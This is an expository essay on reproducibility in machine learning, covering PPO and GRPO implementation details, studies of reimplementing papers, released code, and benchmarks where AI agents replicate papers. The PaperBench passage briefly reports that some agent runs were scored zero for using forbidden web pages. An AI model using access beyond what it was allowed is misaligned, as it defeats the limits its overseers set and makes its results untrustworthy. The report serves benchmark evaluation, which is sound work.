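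A large adjustment can ruin a policy, because the agent collected its data while behaving differently. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method, PPO, that discourages large changes. It compares the new policy with π_old, the policy that collected the data:

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

PPO then maximizes the average, over all the steps in a batch of data, of

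min( r_t(θ) Â_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

The advantage, Â_t, is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average action in that state. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A typical value of ε is 0.2.

Suppose the old policy took an action with a probability of 10 percent, and the action's advantage was +1. Raising the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 12 percent. If the advantage was −1, there is no gain from cutting the probability below 8 percent. PPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

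Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on how much the policy could change. A reader would conclude from these scores that the clipping makes PPO work. Researchers who train language models still start from the same formula. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, restates it.

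### Random seeds and codebases

Training involves chance, since the network starts with random weights and the agent tries random actions. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, varying only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (p = 0.0016).

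Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a result is possible but not how common it is. The possibility was still a serious problem for the field because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

They also ran TRPO from three public codebases with the same settings, on two simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper. These are the average final rewards over five runs:

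| Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The original code scored more than nine times as high as OpenAI's later version on HalfCheetah, and slightly lower on Hopper. Schulman was the first author of both the TRPO paper and the PPO paper, and the PPO paper used the later version, so access to an originator evidently didn't guarantee equivalent code. Someone who wrote a fourth version from the TRPO paper and scored 205 on HalfCheetah could not have told whether their code contained a mistake.

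Henderson and colleagues noted some differences between the codebases, such as how each trained the network that predicts future reward. But *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) observes that they did not identify which differences caused the gaps.

### PPO's advantage over TRPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, did trace the causes for PPO. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard code that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. For example, the code rescaled the rewards and started the networks from a particular kind of random weights. It sometimes reduced the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, during training. It also applied clipping to the value network, the second network, which predicts future reward and helps to estimate the advantage.

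The researchers trained agents with all sixteen combinations of these four additions, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. The agents earned the highest rewards only with the reward scaling, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate. The researchers lacked the computing power to test all nine additions this way.

They then trained both PPO and TRPO with and without PPO's additions, to separate the effect of the additions from that of PPO's published idea. Each number below is an average over at least 80 agents.

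| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

In the usual comparison, PPO with the additions beats TRPO without them by 501 points on Walker2d. When neither method has the additions, PPO trails by 56 points. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and trails by 224 on Humanoid. This last comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but gave PPO the standard one. That advantage can't explain the results without additions, where PPO's lead is much smaller than in the usual comparison or disappears.

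Engstrom's team also trained PPO with the additions but without its clipped objective. It scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, better than PPO with clipping and no additions. This seems to contradict the score of −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues had reported for PPO without clipping. The difference probably comes from tuning. Schulman's team removed the clipping and kept most other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom's team searched for new settings that suited a method without clipping. The measured effect of removing a component depends on the rest of the setup, so two careful teams can get different results for the same component.

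Engstrom and colleagues also found that the ratio regularly went well outside the clipping range, although the formula suggests that clipping would keep it inside. At the start of each update the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, can therefore move the ratio well outside the range. Someone rebuilding PPO from the paper would have had the correct formula but been misled about why it worked.

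### More than fifty choices at once

Testing one detail at a time can mislead when details interact. For example, a learning rate that is good for small batches of data may be bad for large ones. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues wrote a single program with switches for more than fifty design choices, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They first set every switch to match OpenAI's code and checked that the results were similar to those in the PPO paper.

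When they varied everything at random, almost no agent learned anything, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping the rest at settings known to work. For each option they looked at the 95th percentile of the results, which is roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of twenty random settings of the other choices in the group.

The most surprising result was that making the initial weights in the policy network's last layer smaller raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. Papers rarely mentioned the network's initial weights. With smaller weights in the last layer, the agent begins with small actions that hardly depend on what it observes. Rescaling the observations was also essential on every robot except Hopper.

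PPO needed some of the details in OpenAI's code, but not all of them helped. The PPO paper didn't mention the clipping that the code applied to the value network, and this clipping made results worse at every threshold. Rescaling the value network's targets helped a great deal on two robots and hurt on another, and the researchers were not sure why.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that PPO's objective beat five alternatives on four of the five robots when each could be combined with the same extra choices. This doesn't contradict Engstrom's comparison, because TRPO was not among the alternatives, but it suggests that the published idea contributed to PPO's performance.

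The failure of random settings matters to anyone who has only a paper. If ten important choices are missing and each has a one in three chance of a workable guess, all ten guesses will be workable about once in 59,000 attempts. The real odds are better, because more of the possible guesses would work and a skilled engineer guesses much better than chance. But an engineer whose program learns nothing can't tell which guess to revise, whereas someone who starts from working code can change one thing at a time.

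### OpenAI's summarization results

Developers of language models use PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method central to AI alignment because it trains a model towards what people say they prefer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early example, OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing posts from the website Reddit. The method has three stages:

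1. The developers train a language model to imitate summaries written by people.
2. They show people pairs of summaries and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one a person will prefer. If it gives the two summaries scores a and b, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)).
3. They use PPO to train the first model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of stage 1.

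OpenAI had released code, data and a trained model, so Huang and colleagues were not testing the paper alone. They wrote their own program, used a different family of language models, and listed 25 details that they thought a reproduction needed. Finding some of these details required more of the record than finding others.

The code settled how to set the reward model's initial weights. The paper gives their distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network, but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues therefore regard the paper's formula as a typing error, though it may be correct. The second number in this notation is usually a variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) gives a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), which is what programmers normally enter. A reader who had only the formula could easily have entered 1/(d + 1) instead. For a network 2,048 units wide, that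 would make the standard deviation about 0.0005 instead of 0.022, or 45 times too small.

The released model's summaries always ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Huang and colleagues so suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, as it had in an earlier project. OpenAI had also trained on a million examples, although the dataset contained only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues assumed that it had reshuffled and reused the posts, which is probably right. They wouldn't have had to guess about either detail if they could have asked someone who remembered, or if OpenAI's documentation had been slightly fuller.

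Programmers often pad short texts to a standard length with the same marker that signals the end of a text. Training usually ignores padding, and therefore the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop writing. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding symbol, and their models ended their summaries reliably.

The reproduction succeeded in its main aim, finding, as OpenAI had, that larger models wrote better summaries. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The results confirm the trend but not OpenAI's exact numbers, because the reproduction used different models and a different judge.

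Two training runs with the smallest model failed even though they scored higher than the other runs on the quantity that training maximizes. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, and the summaries had words run together without spaces.

Huang and colleagues tested only one of the 25 details by ablation, an optional rescaling of the rewards. The rescaling led to shorter summaries that the judge liked less, though the difference disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. The list is therefore a good guide to what a working program contains, but weaker evidence that each detail is necessary.

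### Averaging the loss over short and long answers

Since the release of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, many groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length before answering. They often use GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage:

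Â = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a paper on such a method contains the sentence "we average the loss", where the loss is the quantity that training minimizes. A batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, perhaps to different questions. A programmer can follow the sentence in two ways:

| Method of averaging | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Total weight, short and long |
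|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then across answers | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Over all tokens together | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 1/11 and 10/11 |

With the first method, the two answers count equally, so each token of the short one counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. If both are correct, training reinforces the tokens of the short answer more strongly, which favours brief correct answers. If both are wrong, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by writing a longer wrong answer.

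With the second method, every token counts equally, and padding a wrong answer brings no such relief. But the long answer now has ten times the total influence of the short one, so the model learns mostly from long answers. Each token's weight also depends on the length of the other answers in the batch. If the second answer had only 100 tokens, each token of the first would count 1/200 instead of 1/1,100.

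In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. If the maximum is 2,000 and the batch has two answers, every token gets a weight of 1/4,000, whatever the answers' lengths. GRPO's published formula instead divides by each answer's own length. DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the formula could explain part of the growth.

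They also objected to dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model gets one of eight answers right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the division multiplies the advantages by about 3. If it gets four right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the factor is 2. Very hard or very easy questions therefore get extra weight. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions.

In an experiment with a small model and school competition problems, answers under GRPO kept getting longer after rewards had nearly stopped improving. This did not happen under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues changed both terms at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their account of the length effect, since answers in its experiments were longer when training included incorrect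 answers as well as correct ones.

Liu and colleagues also found the division in all five public PPO codebases they examined, although PPO's written objective, unlike GRPO's, doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which every text has the same fixed length and the division does no harm. Two teams that had reported increasingly long answers in their reproductions of DeepSeek's result had used PPO code with this fault. A reader of their papers would have ruled out length bias as an explanation, because the published formula doesn't include the division.

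The template, which is the text placed around a question, can matter even more than the averaging. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 percent across five mathematics tests when given the bare question, and 7.9 percent with the template from DeepSeek's paper. After training with a suitable set of questions, it reached around 40 percent either way. The measured gain from training would therefore be about 32 points with the template and about 7 without it.

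Some results don't depend on these details. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) studied what models learn from correct and incorrect answers, and found the same trends when it repeated the experiments with the version of GRPO that removes the length bias. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested many proposed improvements separately in a single framework. Its best recipe used PPO's ordinary clipped loss but averaged it over all tokens and divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This recipe outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, another popular variant.

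By 2026 some of this had become practical advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as GRPO with one or two terms changed. It recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer while accuracy stays the same. A newcomer in 2024 would have had to notice this pattern and work out its cause, or learn it from someone who had.

### Tacit or merely unwritten

Researchers eventually described all these details in words or formulas, so none of them is tacit in Collins's strongest sense. Most were also recorded in public code, but code doesn't show which details matter most. The small initial weights that improved performance on Humanoid by 66 percent look no more important there than the value clipping that made results worse.

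Neither the PPO paper nor the code was a reliable guide alone. Someone who copies the code picks up its useful steps without knowing that they are useful, along with any harmful ones. A programmer who worked strictly from PPO's written objective would have avoided the length bias in the five codebases, but would probably have missed how the initial weights were set.

Whether contact with the originators would have helped depends on what they knew. OpenAI's researchers could presumably have told Huang and colleagues how they reused the posts, which is relational knowledge in Collins's terms. Asking about the length bias would probably have achieved nothing, because the programmers seem not to have noticed it. An outside group with a suspicion and some computing time found it. When the originators haven't noticed a detail, losing them does a rebuilder little harm, provided that the code survives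 and experiments are cheap.

These tests support the economists' view that most so-called tacit knowledge is knowledge nobody has paid to write down, but their design biases them towards that view to some extent. Researchers can only switch a detail on and off after somebody has listed it, and Andrychowicz and colleagues drew their list largely from existing code and earlier papers. The same method cannot test an experimenter's sense that a learning curve looks wrong, or that a surprising gain is probably a bug, because that sense cannot be switched on and off.

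The price of training also limits the method. The robot experiments used tiny networks, so researchers could train thousands of them. Engstrom's policies, for example, had two layers of 64 units. Huang and colleagues trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight expensive processors each, and ran one ablation. Someone rebuilding the largest models may be able to afford only a few full training runs, and will have to choose which details to test based on experience or on small models, which may behave differently.

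## Counts of papers reproduced by people, and how long released code keeps working

The PPO experiments show how much a missing detail can matter, but not how often one prevents someone from reimplementing an ordinary method. The largest body of evidence on that comes from one person. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to reimplement 255 papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5 percent).

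### Raff's 255 reimplementations

The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new algorithm. Raff left out papers by friends and colleagues, and any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. If a paper reported that its method ran 700 times faster than a rival, for example, he accepted 300 times faster, because speed depends heavily on how carefully each program was written. If a paper ranked its algorithm against others, about 90 percent of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10 percent of the published ones.

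He recorded 26 features of the papers and found that ten were significantly related to success. These are some of the largest differences:

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Needed one reading to implement | 45 of 45 |
| Needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 |
| Stated its hyperparameters or how the authors chose them | 138 of 192 |
| Did not state them | 21 of 55 |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 |
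| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 |
| Needed a computer cluster | 0 of 10 |

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole algorithm. This measure is partly circular, because any paper he struggled with scored badly, however well written it was.

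An outline of the algorithm did not always help. Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers that gave one almost as detailed as real code, and 58 of the 79 that gave none. But he reproduced only 23 of the 57 that gave a terse list of steps, for which he often had to refer back to other parts of the paper. He reproduced papers with more tables more often, perhaps because tables give exact numbers to match.

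Raff did not record at the time why attempts failed. He later recalled ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and small unmentioned settings that greatly changed the results. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

Someone other than Raff might have had a different success rate. He wrote many of the programs for his own software library, and some of the algorithms were so well known that he could consult lecture notes. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods. He warns against generalizing from the differences between topics because he was not an expert in all of them.

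### Replies from authors

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and wrote to the authors about 50 of them. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68 percent.

Raff often asked about gaps that had stopped him, so the 50 papers were probably harder than the rest. If so, 1 in 24 is roughly how often a rebuilder succeeds when stuck with nobody to answer questions, which is the position of anyone reviving a dormant agenda. The figure probably exaggerates the value of the answers themselves, because authors who reply to strangers may also write more complete papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. The cancer biology project found no such advantage from helpful authors, but it compared only completed experiments, whereas Raff's figures include the attempts he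 gave up.

### How long the attempts took

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, found start and end dates in his records for 90 of the 162 successes. The median time was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, because a few papers took years. The longest attempt in the original study took four and a half years. These times are in calendar days, from the date in his reference manager to the date he finished the code, including any weeks he spent on other things. They therefore measure how long he was willing to keep coming back to a paper rather than the hours he worked on it.

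He analysed the times with a method from medicine, where researchers study how long patients live although some are still alive when the study ends. In Raff's version, a paper he failed to reproduce is one that he has not reproduced yet. The model is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

Here λ is the rate at which papers still unreproduced after t days are being reproduced, λ₀ is a baseline rate, x lists the paper's features and β gives their weights. The highest readability grade multiplied the rate by 4.46, and the lowest multiplied it by 0.27. Raff describes the first figure as a 4.46-fold reduction in time, but it is strictly a higher chance of success on any given day. He had no record of the time he spent on failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. Assuming the median instead gave similar results.

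In a more flexible version of the model, papers with released code took Raff less time to reproduce, although he had not looked at the code. He suspects that he tried harder because the release gave him confidence in the result, much as the Glasgow physicists persisted with sapphire because they trusted the Moscow group. Authors who release code may also write better papers.

### Papers with code and data, and papers with data only

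Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues compared two release states in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). They chose 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22, without contacting the authors.

| Release state | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
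|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial successes count, the team reproduced 86 percent of the papers with code and data and 33 percent of those with data only.

The team treated each method run on each dataset as one experiment. It called a paper a success if none of the experiments it completed disagreed with the original, even if it did not complete them all. In the five successes with code, the team completed between 10 percent (one experiment out of ten) and 86 percent of the paper's experiments. The 86 percent reproduction rate therefore means that released code usually let strangers get part of a paper working within a week, and that the results from this part usually agreed with the original.

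The numbers are also small. If code made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time.

Problems with data hindered reproduction more than untidy code did. The team failed with all five papers whose dataset did not match the version online, and with all four that did not explain how the data was divided for training and testing. Poorly documented or incomplete code did not prevent success, but the team failed with both papers that came with only a compiled program, which people can run but not read.

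Raff did much better from the papers alone than this team did from papers and data. The time limit probably explains much of the difference, since 10 of the 15 data-only attempts ran out of time, whereas Raff could return to a paper for years. Gundersen and colleagues also wrongly say that Raff raised his success rate from 63.5 to 84 percent by contacting authors. The 84 percent figure covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied.

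### Whether careful authors explain the gap

Neither study assigned code to papers at random. Authors who release code may also run more careful experiments, describe them more fully and choose problems that are easier to repeat. Some of the gap between 86 and 33 percent could therefore be due to these differences rather than the code itself.

Raff's data allow a rough check, because he did not read the code. He reproduced 92 of the 136 papers whose authors had released code (68 percent) and 70 of the 119 whose authors had not (59 percent). This 9-point difference must therefore come from the papers themselves, from Raff's greater persistence with those that had code, or from chance. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of papers without code to about 21 points in favour of papers with it.

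The check suggests that authors' carefulness explains only part of the 53-point gap that Gundersen and colleagues found. It doesn't show how large that part is, because the two studies used different papers and different definitions of success. A better test would give reproducers the same papers with and without the code. Such a test has become affordable now that AI agents can do the work.

### An estimate for 56,800 papers

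*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent.

The conferences' checklists, on which authors report what they have documented, do not seem to have caused the improvement, which began before them and did not generally speed up afterward. Other fields share code much less often. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that 119 of the 820 articles from 2024 in its sample (14.5 percent) shared their code.

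Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent, but they did not rerun anything. They took the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues and multiplied them by the shares of papers in each group:

estimate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

For 2024 this gives 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27, or 0.64. This result equals the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence. Papers that use private data add nothing to the sum.

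The formula assumes that rates from groups of seven and fifteen famous papers, published from 2012 to 2016, apply to every paper in every year. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 49 to 97 percent for the first rate and about 15 to 58 percent for the second. Putting the ends of these intervals into the formula gives estimates from 35 to 78 percent for 2024. The formula also assumes that code causes success, so it attributes any effect of careful authors to code.

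A paper counted as having open code if its text mentioned a link. The models did not check whether the link worked or whether the code was complete or ran. The rise from 11 to 64 percent is therefore good evidence about what authors say they share. The estimate of reproducibility is a projection from 22 papers, and Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain.

### What people find when they use released code

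Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies whose teams ran researchers' shared code and could repeat only 25, 26 and 32 percent of the work they selected, far below the 86 percent. One reason for the difference is that Gundersen's team wrote missing code itself and counted partial successes.

Users' complaints show what goes wrong. On GitHub, the website where most researchers publish code, anyone can open a public thread, called an issue, to report a problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 reports of reproduction problems with the code of 1,149 machine learning papers from three conferences between 2022 and 2026. They sorted the reports into four kinds:

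- the program crashes at once, for example because a library is missing;
- the program crashes later, during training or evaluation;
- the released setup does not match the paper, because its settings, data, trained model or method of evaluation differ or are missing;
- the program runs to the end but gives different numbers from the paper.

The third kind, which Li and colleagues call "silent wrong setup", made up 52 to 59 percent of the reports in every group of papers. It is the most dangerous for a rebuilder who can't ask the authors, because each script may run without an error to show that something is wrong.

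These figures do not show what share of released code has problems, because the collection includes only papers with at least one report. Users may report only the first problem they meet, and code that nobody tries to run gets no reports. Li and colleagues also had an AI agent read the papers and code and list likely problems. They selected 89 papers that each had a single report and where the agent's top finding did not match that report. They checked those findings by hand, and all of them described a plausible problem with evidence in the files.

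The threads can also be useful after a research group has gone. People had closed 4,286 of the 7,553, in some cases after the authors answered a question or corrected the code. Such a thread preserves a little of the contact with authors that later rebuilders can't have, but someone who saves only the program files will lose it.

Mismatches between a paper and its code are harder to find because the code may work perfectly. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gathered 92 of them from 72 papers, using GitHub threads and published reproduction reports. It excluded ordinary bugs and settings that a user can easily change. In one example, the paper describes multiplying a layer's signals by one computed number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers to between 0 and 1, so the multiplier can only weaken a signal.

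In 55 percent of the mismatches, the code did something different from what the paper described. In about a third, it contained an important step that the paper left out, and in the rest it lacked a step that the paper described. About half of all mismatches concerned the algorithm's main logic or the loss function.

The 92 mismatches are probably a small fraction of those that exist. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the output of three language models on 20 papers by hand and counted 129 mismatches, more than six per paper. The papers came from their own collection, so the average may be lower elsewhere. The best models found only 46.7 percent of the original 92, and all the models had the most trouble with steps that the paper omitted. Someone who has both a paper and its code will therefore probably find that they disagree, and may have to run both versions to learn which one produced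 the published result.

### Code that stops running

Raff's success in reproducing a paper did not depend significantly on when it appeared, although the oldest was from 1984. Code ages faster than text because a program relies on libraries, a programming language and an operating system that other people keep changing. For example, the developers of Python, the main language of machine learning, stopped supporting version 2 in January 2020, and many programs written for version 2 do not run under version 3.

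The journal *ReScience C* ran a Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, which invited researchers to run the code behind papers they had published at least a decade earlier. In a 2020 article for *Nature*, Jeffrey Perkel reported that 35 people entered with 43 papers, and that 28 of these papers led to a report. This is encouraging for ten-year-old software, but the entrants were volunteers who could draw on old disks and their own memories of the work, so a stranger would probably do worse. The 15 papers without a report were not necessarily failures, since some entrants may have run out of time.

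Automated tests run without the authors' help give much lower figures. Many researchers publish their analyses as Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, results and explanation. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub for a study published in 2019. Of those they tried to run, 24 percent finished without an error and 4 percent gave the same results as before. Many of the notebooks were exercises or rough drafts that nobody had meant to preserve.

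Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen (2024) restricted a similar test to notebooks that accompanied biomedical articles:

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Python notebooks with a list of the libraries they needed | 15,817 |
| All listed libraries installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results | 879 |

Only 5.6 percent of the notebooks tested reproduced their original results. A third failed because at least one listed library would not install. Most of the others crashed after their listed libraries had installed, often because they needed a library missing from the list or a data file that was not included.

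Automated reruns understate how much code a person could get working, since a competent programmer can often replace a missing library or correct a file path in a few minutes. They also can't show how quickly code stops working, because some code fails on other machines from the day it is released, such as a notebook that refers to a file on its author's laptop. To measure how long code keeps working, somebody would have to run it at regular intervals from its release.

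### Results that depended on a company's model

A rebuilder can repair an old program but cannot restore a withdrawn model that ran only on a company's computers. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a language model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, counted about a hundred academic papers that had used it. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could still apply for access. In January 2024, it shut down several more of its older models, including text-davinci-003, which many published experiments had used.

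Such papers may come with all their code and data, and would then count as fully open in the analysis by Coakley and colleagues, but nobody can rerun the experiments without the model. A later team can try the same prompts on a newer model, but this is a replication, and a different result would not show whether the original was wrong or the models differed.

Gundersen and colleagues also worried that when a model's code and training data are secret, outsiders can't investigate what causes its behaviour, even while the model is available. Research that uses models with downloadable weights avoids both problems if somebody keeps a copy of the exact version.

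### What an archive can save

Archiving prevents some of these losses completely and others hardly at all.

| Loss | What would prevent it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The code's web page disappears | A copy in a permanent archive, with the discussion threads | Nothing, if the copy is complete |
| Libraries change or vanish | Copies of the exact versions, stored with the code | Hardware that can still run them |
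| A dataset changes online | A copy of the version used and the list of which items served for training and testing | Data that privacy or copyright rules forbid sharing |
| Trained weights disappear | A copy of the weights | How to train a similar model |
| A company withdraws its model | The company's own copy, with access for researchers | Everything except saved prompts and answers, if the company refuses |
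| Paper and code disagree | A record of which version of the code produced each result | The authors' reasons |

Most of these measures are easy while the group still exists and impossible afterwards. Withdrawn models are an exception, because only their owners can preserve them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise protects the weights from deletion but does not entitle outsiders to use them.

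A container, which stores a program with its libraries, also preserves the program's mistakes. A group that expects to stop work could learn more about the gaps in its record by asking an outsider to install everything on a clean machine and repeat one main result. The outsider would find the missing files and unexplained settings while the group was still there to supply or explain them.

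## What AI agents reproduce from papers, with and without code

A group that wants an outsider to test its record can now use an AI agent. Whoever sets up the agent can prevent it from contacting the authors, which puts it in nearly the same position as someone who has only the record. But the agent may have seen the paper's code, or discussion of it, during training, and it may fail at tasks an experienced engineer would find easy.

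### PaperBench

OpenAI published an early test of this kind, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. It used 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had chosen for special presentation in 2024. An agent had to write a program that repeated a paper's experiments from scratch. The researchers then ran the program on a clean machine, so that an agent could not type in the expected numbers. Agents could use the internet, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The researchers scored 10 of the 646 runs zero because the agents had used forbidden pages.

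The researchers spent several weeks on each paper with one of its authors, breaking the replication down into a tree of requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 small requirements, each of which an attempt passes or fails. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether its result matched the paper. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

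score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If an experiment had one requirement of each kind with equal weights, correct code that ran but gave the wrong result would score 67 percent. An average score of 21 percent therefore doesn't mean that an agent replicated a fifth of the papers.

That was the best score at the launch, achieved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning met 41.4 percent of the weighted requirements after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent. The people would probably have done better with the weeks or months that Raff allowed himself.

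PaperBench gives agents slightly more than the paper alone. The researchers collected clarifications from the original authors and gave them to every agent in an addendum, but the agents could not ask the authors further questions. The agents would presumably have scored lower without the addenda.

Code that looked right was a weak predictor of matching results. When graded on code alone, o1 scored 43.4 percent, and these scores correlated at 0.48 with its scores on the full test. The agents' programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the researchers allowed 12 hours.

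Newer agents are better at such work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to replicate papers. On papers it had not trained on, it outperformed two much more recent general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Faraday directs other coding agents, so the whole system has more resources than Faraday's size suggests. The tasks came from a new collection, so the result can't be converted into a PaperBench score. But it suggests that replication is partly a skill an agent can learn by practising on many papers, as Raff presumably did.

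### RECLAIM and the three release states

PaperBench withheld the authors' code from every agent. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents whatever each paper's authors had released, and compared papers according to what was available. It used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference.

They fixed one target for each paper before any agent started, choosing the result of the cheapest experiment that would still support the paper's central claim. For one paper, which proposes a way of adapting an image-recognition model, the target was 79.42 percent accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. The agent received the paper, any supplement, links to the released material and the target number, but had to work out the experimental settings itself. It had up to 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

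A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each attempt from its logs and saved files, and treated the agent's own report as unproven. It scored attempts from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as a reproduction. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts agreed fairly well with theirs (F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall |
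|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 14 papers (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 9 papers (27%) |
| No code, though the data is public | 33 | 15% | 4 papers (12%) |

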